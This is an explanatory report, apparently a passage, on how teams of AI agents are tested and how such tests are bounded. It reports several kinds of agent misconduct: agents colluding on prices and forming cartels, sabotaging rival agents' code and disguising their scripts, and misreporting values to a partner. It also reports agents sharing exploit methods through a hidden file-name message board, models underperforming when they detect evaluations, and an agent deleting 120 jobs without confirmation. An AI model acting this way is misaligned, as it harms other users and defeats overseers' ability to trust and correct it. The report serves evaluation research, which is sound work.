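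However, the one-shot comparison removes both the discussion with other agents and the 19 further rounds. A lone agent that spent 20 rounds rereading its own arguments might drift just as far.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the points where two discussions diverge. A language model scores every possible next token, and in these runs it always chose the one with the highest score. The researchers slightly or strongly disturbed the model's internal state at a chosen token, then checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) where the top two scores were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where they were far apart.

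Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions run to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the committee's preferences or decision changed in only four, including three that ended with a different decision. Because the text had already changed in all 15 discussions, three in 15 is not a rate for committees in general. The researchers also state that they did not compare the committee with a lone agent. Their experiment shows how a small change can affect a final decision, but not that a group magnifies the change more than one agent would.

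The engineer can act on these results without knowing the cause. One successful run of Copilot, Codex and Claude is weak evidence that the next will succeed, so a test should repeat the job with several rewordings that keep its meaning. If the engineer knew the cause, they could tell whether cheaper tests of one agent could reveal the same problem.

### The same model alone and in an organisation

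A changed decision is not necessarily harmful. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared how ethically a model behaved alone and in a group. They gave the same request to a single agent and to an organisation of agents with different roles, all running the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents worked as consultants for clients who wanted, for example, to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based each of these tasks on a real case in which a US agency had acted against a company. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

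For the consultancy tasks, the single agent also received a list of the organisation's roles and an instruction to imagine their discussion. This made the two conditions more alike. A grading model then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisation's. Part of the gap arose because the single agent refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that did the job, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organisations, also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

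The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then excluded them from later emails. This exclusion requires more than one agent, whereas a single agent could also be given narrow instructions.

The gap also depended on the model and the task. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 reduced the consultancy gap from 0.483 to 0.045 and the sepsis gap from 0.154 to 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in the news task stayed at 0.142, because the newer model improved the single agent and the organisation equally. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models, one of which scored low on ethics in both conditions. An engineer who measures a gap with one model therefore can't assume it will be the same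 after an upgrade.

Discussion can also shift a model's moral judgements even without a division of labour. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models discussing moral dilemmas in groups were more willing to accept harm to one person for the good of many than the same models judging alone.

### Agents that pass work down a line

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 15 risks, usually with ten or fewer runs per condition. In one simulation, five agents handled a medical case in turn. The second agent followed current guidelines and recommended the correct treatment, Plan A. The third was told to act as a biased senior doctor and recommended Plan B. The fourth checked for problems such as allergies, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

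The final plan was A in all ten runs when the last two agents' instructions did not mention the third agent's standing. When the instructions described the third agent as highly experienced, the final plan was B, the wrong one, in all ten runs, even though the same instructions warned that authorities may be wrong.

Another simulation included a comparison with a lone agent. When a user asked for a trip to a place with an ambiguous name, such as Springfield, GPT-4o working alone asked which place the user meant, but as the planner in a travel-booking team it chose one and carried on. The teams never asked for clarification in any of the four scenarios, two about travel and two about share trading, each run three times.

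The planner went wrong before any other agent had sent it a message, so its role of turning requests into itineraries is a more likely cause than interaction. Testing the planner alone with the same instructions would probably have revealed the fault. The engineer should test Claude alone with the instructions it will have in the repository, rather than rely on tests its maker ran without them.

Some conduct requires a partner. Huang and colleagues simulated two drones exploring a grid. The first had a complete map and reported each target's value to the second. Its instructions were to put the team's score first and its own second. Across eight runs it misreported 72 of 128 values, including some in every run. In one run it repeatedly understated the value of the best targets, then took them for itself.

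Even so, a tester could look for this with only one real agent. The second drone could be a simple script that always goes to the target with the highest reported value. Anthropic used scripted partners to test how easily its models are deceived. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect this because the scouts' reports overlapped. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

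A tester can examine how agents respond to a given message one agent at a time, because each agent's response is part of its policy. This becomes impractical when every reply changes the next one, as in the naming game with ten letters. An interaction effect there still comes from the members' policies, but the tester may have to run the whole team to see it.

Instructions against a risk can help without removing it. In another of the simulations, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If they asked for more than 20 in total, each received

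amount received = request × (20 / total requested)²

If five agents each request 4 units, each gets 4. If they each request 8, each gets only 8 × (20/40)² = 2, so all of them lose by asking for more. Agents told to prioritise avoiding an overload wasted less capacity than agents told to prioritise their own results, but they still overloaded the server. A hard limit of 4 units per agent would have prevented the overloads regardless of the agents' instructions.

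### Sellers that stop competing

Huang and colleagues also had three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 each to supply. In each round the seller with the lowest price won the sale, and sellers who tied shared the profit. If all three charged 15, each would earn (15 − 10)/3 = 1.67 per round, or 16.7 over ten rounds. A seller that dropped its price to 14 would earn 4 in that round, but if the others then cut their prices towards 10, all three would earn little afterwards.

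The sellers could message one another, and their instructions did not mention fixing prices. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high. Collusion occurred in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient personality. These numbers are too small to show that the personality mattered. Even if the last two sets of instructions had the same effect, three collusive runs out of ten would all fall in the same group of five about one time in six.

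Anthropic found collusion more readily with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic did not publish the share of runs in which this happened.

Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because copies of one model often make the same choice without contact. When 30 agents running the same model began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. A tester could have predicted this by running one agent 30 times. To distinguish collusion from shared habits, the tester would need to run the same sellers with one another's prices hidden. If they all still charged 15, their interaction would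 not be the cause.

Shared habits can also do harm. In one run, Anthropic's agents had to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that checked the queue up to 30 times a second. The queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. One agent checking this often might have caused no trouble, so the tester would have to predict both the habit and what happens when many agents share it.

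Training can make collusion more likely. Claude agents formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left those parts out of the training for Opus 4.8. A cartel needs several members, but here Anthropic could prevent cartels by changing how it trained each agent.

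### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also fail by overlooking something that one member knows. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better.

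Anthropic ran 400 such episodes with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

The discussion may not have caused these errors. Four agents who voted without talking might also choose wrongly, because the facts they all have are misleading. A vote before the discussion would show whether talking helped or hurt. Without one, the experiment shows only that most groups failed to use what their members knew. Either way, the engineer faces the risk that Codex knows why a change is unsafe but cannot persuade the others.

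### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The strongest evidence of conduct that depends on other agents comes from a conflict over shared code. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

All the models tested soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. Opus 4.8 gave one such script a random, harmless-looking name so that its rivals' scripts would not find it, a precaution that makes sense only against an opponent that is fighting back.

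The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to a settlement. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or did not end at all. Even with Mythos 5, some runs reached a truce only after one agent had locked the others out and later reversed this. A company could lose hours of work in the meantime.

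Some settlements were also less neutral than they looked. Mythos 5 agents sometimes agreed to compare the three versions and keep the fastest. In one case, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that seemed fair but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set, so two of the three users would not have got what they asked for.

A lone agent has no rivals to sabotage, so comparing these runs with an ordinary solo run would reveal little. A better control would pair one agent with a simple program that keeps restoring the old code. If the agent disabled that program just as readily, a solo test with an obstacle would be enough to reveal the tendency to sabotage. Only a test with several agents could show how much each agent's defences provoke the next attack, or whether the agents can settle the conflict.

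Agents that share code can avoid conflict. In another experiment, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a game together. Older models often edited the same files and then abandoned changes that clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its work. Counting only merged changes would therefore miss an important difference in how much these models shared files.

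### Whether the settings are too contrived

A sceptic can object that researchers built many of these failures into their experiments. They told the senior doctor to be biased, gave three agents tasks that could not all succeed, and chose a market where only price mattered. Agents in a real company may have more time, clearer instructions and a person to ask, so they may never behave this way.

The experiments did not guarantee failure, however. Huang and colleagues asked one agent to pass a secret number to another while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numerical information. The agents had not agreed on a code in advance, and they failed in all ten runs. They ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do. Anthropic based its experiment on a conflict over programming languages on behaviour it had seen in real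 use.

Less restricted studies have also found harmful conduct. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) gave agents email accounts, chat and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks working with the agents and trying to make them fail. The 11 case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. But people started most of the agents' actions, and the study set out to find weaknesses rather than measure how common they were. It is therefore better evidence about agents under pressure from people than about agents left to interact with each other.

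More serious incidents have occurred outside group experiments, without anyone planning the interaction. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents in a security test attacked another company, Hugging Face, and used file names as a hidden message board. They shared methods there, and at least one gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue. But Anderson thinks the agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have spread and strengthened misconduct that began in individual agents. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the test.

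Many agents placed together do not always interact much. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) studied 3.5 million comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. 65% of the comments shared no distinctive words with the post they appeared under, so much of the apparent discussion was agents writing side by side. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test that separates real coordination from behaviour that merely changes at the same time. In a guessing game without direct messages, groups with basic instructions showed strong patterns over time but little coordination between members.

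The sceptic's objection therefore applies more to how often these effects occur than to whether they exist. When an experiment makes conflict certain, its results show what agents do in a conflict but not how often they will have one. The engineer can estimate the two separately. Suppose past work orders show that two agents receive incompatible instructions in one job out of 200, and in staged conflicts one agent locks the other out 40% of the time. The expected lock-out rate is then 0.5% × 40% = 0.2%, or one job in 500. This estimate holds only if the staged conflicts resemble the real ones and the company keeps using the same models and instructions.

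## What can be proved or estimated about teams never tested?

The engineer can run Copilot, Codex and Claude together many times, but agents that took no part in any test may join the repository later. For teams that include these agents, the engineer needs a bound, which is a limit on how often or how badly a team can fail, stated with its assumptions. A bound might come from a mathematical proof, a random sample of teams, or a set of teams chosen to cover many combinations. Each method assumes something about the untested teams, and the bound may not hold if that assumption is false.

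### No agent can learn to work with every partner

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no agent can learn to cooperate with every partner willing to cooperate if partners may adapt to the agent's behaviour. When partners can adapt, this rules out what would be the most useful bound for untested teams.

A small repeated game shows the difficulty. In each round, a newcomer and a partner choose at the same time, and the table gives the newcomer's payoff.

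| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer goes left** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Newcomer goes right** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The partner is one of two kinds. The first goes left for as long as the newcomer does, but plays safe forever if the newcomer ever goes right. The second does the same with left and right swapped. Either would cooperate perfectly with a newcomer that always went in its preferred direction, but the newcomer has to move before it knows which partner it has. If it goes left, it will average 2 with the first kind and 1 with the second. The highest expected average it can guarantee with either is 1.5, which it gets by tossing a coin at the start and sticking with the result. That is half a point less than it could get if it knew its partner's kind.

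These partners never forgive a mistake, so Loftin and Oliehoek also considered forgiving ones. If the newcomer settles on one action for good, a forgiving partner eventually gives it the same average payoff whatever happened earlier. The newcomer still has no reliable way to learn. Suppose there are ten levers and a round pays 1 if both players choose the same one. The partner starts by choosing at random, and what it does next depends on the newcomer's learning algorithm:

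- **The newcomer eventually settles on a lever.** Someone who knows the algorithm can work out a round by which it has almost certainly settled. At least one lever is its final choice no more than one time in ten. The partner waits until that round, then matches the newcomer only on that lever. The newcomer has usually settled on another one, and its expected average is about 0.2 at most. Settling on the right lever would have earned 1.
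- **The newcomer never stops trying other levers.** The partner predicts how long the newcomer will stay with its current lever, and waits slightly longer before matching it. The newcomer nearly always leaves too soon and averages about 0.1, although staying with any lever would eventually have earned 1 per round.

An algorithm might also decide by chance whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that with N levers, some forgiving partner holds any algorithm's average below the best possible by almost

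½ × ((N − 2) / N)²

or more. This is 0.32 for ten levers and approaches 0.5 as the number of levers grows.

The theorem rules out a certificate that covers every partner, but it does not imply that Claude will fail with Codex. The partner in the proof is designed around the newcomer's algorithm and need not benefit from its own behaviour. For algorithms that may or may not settle, this partner might be impossible to run on any computer. It is still unknown whether a practical algorithm could cope with every partner that a computer can run.

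### Assumptions that make learning possible

A guarantee therefore has to rest on an assumption about the partners. Type-based reasoning assumes that the partner's type is on a given list. Another option is to assume that the partner responds to a change in the newcomer's behaviour within a fixed time. For example, if 50 rounds are always enough to see the response, the newcomer can try each action for 50 rounds and compare the results. Learning algorithms with guarantees exist for this case.

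However, some ordinary partners break this assumption. A partner might keep count of everything the newcomer has done and choose the best reply to that record. If the newcomer has gone left for 1,000 rounds, it must go right for more than 1,000 before the partner follows. A fair trial therefore takes longer when the two have worked together for longer.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, instead assume that the partner comes from a group whose members already cooperate well. Members may have different, private preferences, but they meet two conditions. Each member is consistent, which means it earns nearly as much as its best single action would have earned against its partner's actual moves. Any two members are also compatible, which means that when they play each other, they very probably do about as well as in some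 equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both players. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone.

These conditions do not guarantee cooperation at a first meeting, because the members may rely on a private handshake. Suppose each player makes three opening moves, choosing from four actions each time, and these moves tell the other what it wants. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible joint openings. If all are equally common and a newcomer has seen half of them, it meets an unfamiliar one half the time and then has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing its own three moves correctly. It fails in

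½ × 63/64 = 49%

of meetings. The partner then falls back on protecting its own interests and may never reveal what it wants.

Records of the members working together make a guarantee possible. Loftin and colleagues' newcomer first imitates a member for long enough to get through the opening and learn how the pair usually plays. It then commits to a strategy that lets the partner do at least as well as in that usual play. A consistent partner will find a reply that does as well, or nearly as well. The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, which Loftin and colleagues expect to go along with the newcomer's own in practical tasks.

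The number of records needed still grows exponentially, but with the length of the opening rather than the whole game. If members are compatible but not consistent, one wrong move can provoke lasting punishment, so the newcomer may have to imitate perfectly throughout. The company could use logs of Copilot and Codex working together as the records, if both agents meet the two conditions and keep behaving as they did in the logs.

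### What 300 clean trials establish

A sample needs no theory of how partners behave. Suppose the engineer draws teams at random from those the company expects to use, runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

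The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. With 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of 300 trials would come out clean.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or about ten times as many trials for each tenfold reduction in the limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gives 299 for tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur concludes that current test collections are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

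The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they may not be if the engineer gets 300 trials by running ten teams 30 times each. In the extreme case where each team either always fails or never does, the 29 repeats per team add no information, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%. Drawing a new team for every trial avoids this problem.

The trials must also come from the same distribution as the teams in use. Suppose 5% of the company's future teams include an agent or a set of instructions that was outside the range it sampled. The trials give no information about those teams, so a safe limit has to allow for all of them failing:

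overall rate ≤ 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

The limit rises from 1% to about 6%. Ten times as many trials would lower it only to 5.1%, and no number of trials could bring it below 5%. Reducing the share of unfamiliar teams from 5% to 1% would lower the limit to 2% with no extra trials. The company could do this by controlling which agents may join, which doesn't require predicting how a team will behave. But the 5% share is an estimate, and a new product could change it suddenly.

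Even a team that has already been tested can fall outside the tested distribution if its members can tell when they are being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If they behave differently in ordinary work, trials without failures provide little evidence about that work.

A cruder limit requires no joint trials at all. Suppose Copilot misses 10% of dangerous changes when it reviews code, and so does Codex. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same change 1% of the time. Without that assumption, *R-BED* uses the Fréchet bounds:

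max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(a, b)

where a and b are the two failure rates. Both reviewers therefore miss between 0% and 10% of dangerous changes. The second reviewer might catch everything the first one misses or nothing at all. The bound also assumes that each agent still misses 10% when they work together, which would be false if Codex checked less carefully after seeing Copilot's approval.

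### Covering every pair with 21 teams

Random draws can miss an unusual combination for a long time. If the company has a list of the agents that might join, it can instead choose teams so that certain combinations are sure to appear. With 20 types of agent, the number of different teams of five is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 15,504

Also counting teams with more than one copy of the same agent would bring the total to 42,504. Nobody is likely to test them all, but 21 well-chosen teams can include every pair of types at least once.

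The construction starts with 21 types, which can be arranged in 21 groups of five so that any two types share exactly one group. Each group contains ten pairs, so the 21 groups cover all 210 pairs. Removing one type leaves a gap in each of the five groups it belonged to, and any other type can fill each gap. The remaining 20 types form 190 pairs, and every pair still shares at least one group.

| Combination | Number among 20 types | Number in one team of five | Most that 21 teams can include |
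|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 10 | 190 |
| Trios | 1,140 | 10 | 210 |
| Groups of four | 4,845 | 5 | 105 |
| Whole teams | 15,504 | 1 | 21 |

The 21 teams will expose any failure that occurs whenever two particular types work together. For example, if Codex always overwrites files that Claude has claimed, this will show up in the team containing both. If a clash happens only one time in ten, it probably won't show up in a single run. Running each team 29 times (21 × 29 = 609 runs in total) gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

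This assumes that the other three members do not hide the clash, as a careful reviewer might by restoring the lost file. It also assumes that roles do not matter. In the maze experiments, a pair's score depended on which agent spoke first, and testing each pair in only one order would have missed this.

Tests can miss failures that require three particular members. Suppose one agent labels unfamiliar files as unused, another asks for files with that label to be deleted, and a third has permission to delete them. Any two of these agents are harmless together, but all three can delete working code. The 21 teams include at most 210 of the 1,140 trios, or 18%, so the tests would probably miss this failure. Covering every trio would take at least 114 teams, and tests of those teams could still miss failures that require four members.

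Pair coverage also says nothing about agents that are not on the list. Villin and colleagues offer a bound for these if each new partner behaves much like a tested one. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in how likely each is to take every possible action, in the situation where they differ most. If every new partner is within a distance ε of a tested one, an agent's expected score with the new partner differs from its score with the tested one by less than

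ε × T² × r / 2

where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward or penalty in one step. With ε = 0.01, r = 1 and 20 steps, the difference is less than 2 points out of a possible 20. With 400 steps the formula gives 800 points, but the agent can score only 400, so the bound is useless.

The bound can be far more cautious than observed results suggest. Villin and colleagues paired six policies with 512 new partners, all fairly close to the nine used in training, in a three-round game where each player can cooperate or betray the other. No policy had a lower worst-case score with the new partners than with the old ones. But the researchers could generate partners at a known distance from the training partners. An engineer can't measure that distance between an old and a new version of Codex, because it's impossible to compare them in every situation they might face, and they could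 differ most in one that nobody tested.

### Searching for the worst partner

Sampling and coverage choose teams without regard to the agent's weaknesses. A search uses the results with one partner to choose the next, with the aim of finding the partner with which the agent does worst. Researchers often search for the highest regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable score with a partner and the score the agent obtained, because a search for the lowest score can simply find a partner that refuses to work.

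Suppose the agent scores 4 with a partner that does nothing, and no agent could score more than 5, so its regret is 1. With another partner it scores 60 when 95 was possible, so its regret is 35. The search should report the second partner, because the agent could have done much better with it.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train agents. It creates a teammate that gives the agent high regret, trains the agent with that teammate and all the earlier ones, and repeats both steps. Its agents had the highest average score on five of six tasks, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates in each.

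But a teammate can produce high regret without being useful for training. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that cooks well but shuts down permanently if anyone comes too close. A partner that keeps its distance does well, so an agent that comes too close has high regret. But once the robot has stopped in a narrow kitchen, nobody can finish a dish, and the agent learns little from continuing. ROTATE therefore measures regret from every point the game reaches, not just from the start, and rewards the teammate for remaining able to cooperate with someone from there. In a small game with a sabotage move, teammates trained only on regret from the start were almost certain to sabotage in over a third of situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did.

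*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the partner's policy to be the best possible reply to at least one policy that a teammate might follow. This rules out pure sabotage, and the researchers also use it to search for weaknesses in trained agents. The robot chef could still pass, since its behaviour may be the best reply to a teammate who keeps out of its way. The choice of condition therefore affects which failures the search can find.

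An agent can have high regret without having a fault. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents simultaneously pick one of two objects each and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always picks the first object, and another always picks the second. An agent that picks the first object with probability q fails with the first teammate at rate q and with the second at rate 1 − q. At least one of these rates is 50% or more, so no agent can have low regret with both teammates.

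A tester can also underestimate regret, because the search for the best achievable score may not find it. If the best achievable score is 95 but the tester's strongest agent reaches only 70, an agent that scores 65 appears to have a regret of 5 when its true regret is 30.

### Why an unsuccessful search is not a proof

The clearest evidence on what searches find and miss comes from competitive games. There the partner is an opponent, so it makes sense to search for one that lowers the tested agent's score. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained opponents against simulated robots that were already skilled. In one game, a robot had to run past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, and blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1%. The blocker trained against this runner won 86% without ever standing up, by falling into positions that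 disrupted the runner's behaviour. A tester who had tried only random and motionless blockers would have thought the runner very safe against odd opponents.

Highly skilled programs can still have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but lost to human amateurs. Training these opponents took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

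KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from this attack, and the original attacker stopped winning. A tester who stopped there would have reported success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, raised the attacker's win rate against the improved program from 0% to 92% by retraining it. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. Three of the intermediate versions seemed harder to beat, but the final attacker beat them all. The researchers think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

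A search that finds a bad partner proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Finding none proves little, because a search that started elsewhere or ran longer might still find one. The 3/n limit does not apply either, since the search did not draw partners at random from those the agent will meet. For the same reason, a successful search does not show how often the agent will meet such a partner. A weakness that takes weeks of training to exploit may never matter if the agent's teammates are trying to complete the task.

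A failed search for harmful behaviour can be evidence of safety if the tester knows how often the search succeeds on unsafe and acceptable systems. In an example from Kaur, a method provokes harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It therefore finds nothing in 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so finding nothing divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. An initial probability of 50% would fall to 10%. An ordinary benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 trials without harm to provide as much evidence. But a method that provokes harm from 90% of both kinds of system provides no evidence when it fails.

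The engineer could estimate these rates by planting known faults in some copies of an agent and counting how many the search finds. The estimate would be too favourable if planted faults were easier to find than faults nobody has thought of.

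## Tests before deployment: present practice and a worked plan

Developers publish many of their tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, these cards had included only two tests of agents in groups by August 2026. These were a set of basic teamwork measures in the card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson concludes that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do.

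That count may already be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card Anthropic published in November and titles one part "The Anti-Swarm".

### What Anthropic tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 measures teamwork with two benchmarks. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web. In ProgramBench, they rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the original code. Anthropic compared a single agent with teams of five or ten, in which one agent acted as lead and all could send messages. It also tested a lead agent that could create its own helpers.

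A team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. The team took about a sixth of the time but cost more. On ProgramBench, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent took.

These results can help a customer decide whether to run several copies of Opus 5, but they are little help to an engineer whose team also includes Codex, because every agent in the tests ran the same model and worked towards the same goal. Anthropic scored accuracy, speed and cost, but not damage to anyone else's work. In its own research on groups of agents, Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. The research suggests that they have more trouble when they must treat one another as lasting peers with separate goals and nobody in charge.

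Anthropic looks for harmful conduct in a separate audit. An investigator model puts the tested model through about 1,600 simulated scenarios, twice each, and another model scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. One of the scores measures whether the model cooperates when what appears to be another AI asks it to undermine a safety measure or copy itself to an unauthorised server.

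Some of the other scores also matter in a shared workspace. In one session, Opus 5 had a reminder to get the user's confirmation before deleting anything, but it decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" counted as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. An agent that interprets permission this loosely could also delete another firm's files.

Anthropic explains how it meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers California's law on frontier AI. But there are still no accepted standards for testing teams of agents. Reid and colleagues, in their report for the Australian government, list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

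### Risk analysis inside one organisation

An earlier guide from the same research group offers methods for companies that run several agents of their own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from six ways in which such a team can fail:

- One agent's errors spread through the team.
- Messages lose information or lead to endless loops.
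- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- Agents endorse one another's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Each agent pursues its own target, and the overall result suffers.

The guide recommends studying these failures with simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. Reid and colleagues judge each method by its validity. A valid test measures what the tester thinks it measures, gives consistent results and matches what happens in real use. Reid and colleagues expect no single method to be valid enough, because scientists understand language models poorly, so they advise testers to combine several methods and to increase the agent team's exposure to real consequences in stages.

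A simulation can give consistent results that don't hold in deployment. Suppose a company tests whether its purchasing agent will understand a supplier's agent by having a second copy of its own agent play the supplier. The two copies may agree on prices and delivery dates in every run because they interpret "end of the month" in the same way. The real supplier's agent may interpret it differently, and more simulated runs would not reveal the difference.

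The guide assumes that one organisation controls every agent. In a workspace shared by several firms, a developer can't inspect or configure the other firms' agents, and their owners may want different things. The developer can still use the guide's methods, but has to obtain those agents or build stand-ins for them.

### Failure rates in simulated offices

The most detailed test of office teams so far comes from *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and LMU Munich. *EAIR* defines each risk by an operation and a property that the operation must preserve. For example, several service agents may compensate a customer, and the total must stay below a shared cap. A run counts as an interaction failure if it breaks the property and the record shows, step by step, how the interaction contributed.

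They built five simulated workflows and ran them with ten models from seven companies.

| Workflow | What should hold | Runs in which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Five service roles compensate one customer | The total stays below the shared cap | 47 of 60 |
| A vice-president with power over the reviewer blames a supplier for a fault | The report does not wrongly blame the supplier | 24 of 120 |
| A discount request passes through several hands | The customer's email gives its true status | 38 of 150 |
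| A specialist agent answers a question passed on by another | The requester learns only what they may see | 70 of 90 |
| The team chooses a reviewer for a contract | The contract goes to the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |

In the second workflow, only 2 of 120 reports wrongly blamed the supplier when the same claim came from an intern. In the fourth workflow, the specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs.

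A test that measured only task completion would have missed many of these failures, because a customer can be satisfied with a payment that breaks the cap. Ma and colleagues therefore record, for every run, whether the failure was possible, whether an intermediate step went wrong, whether the failure occurred, whether it reached the final decision or the outside world, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the team finished its task. In the discount workflow, wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 runs, and later steps stopped it from reaching the customer in 60 of them.

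No model was the safest in all five workflows. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different workflows was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer who tests only whether an agent respects spending caps therefore learns little about how it handles confidential files.

The researchers also tested repairs. In the fourth workflow, the repaired software sent the original requester's permissions along with the question, so that the specialist's answer could not exceed them. After the repairs, the original failure occurred in 3 of 100 runs across the five workflows, all in the discount workflow. The other four had no such failures in 20 runs each. For each of those four, this is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, but it is still a large improvement for the compensation and specialist workflows, where more than three-quarters of the original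 runs had failed. An audit of the repaired runs found 30 further problems, so passing a retest for one failure did not mean that a workflow was free of others.

These rates are for one model at a time, with 6 to 24 runs per model in each workflow. A workspace that mixes models from several makers could do better or worse.

### A plan for one new agent

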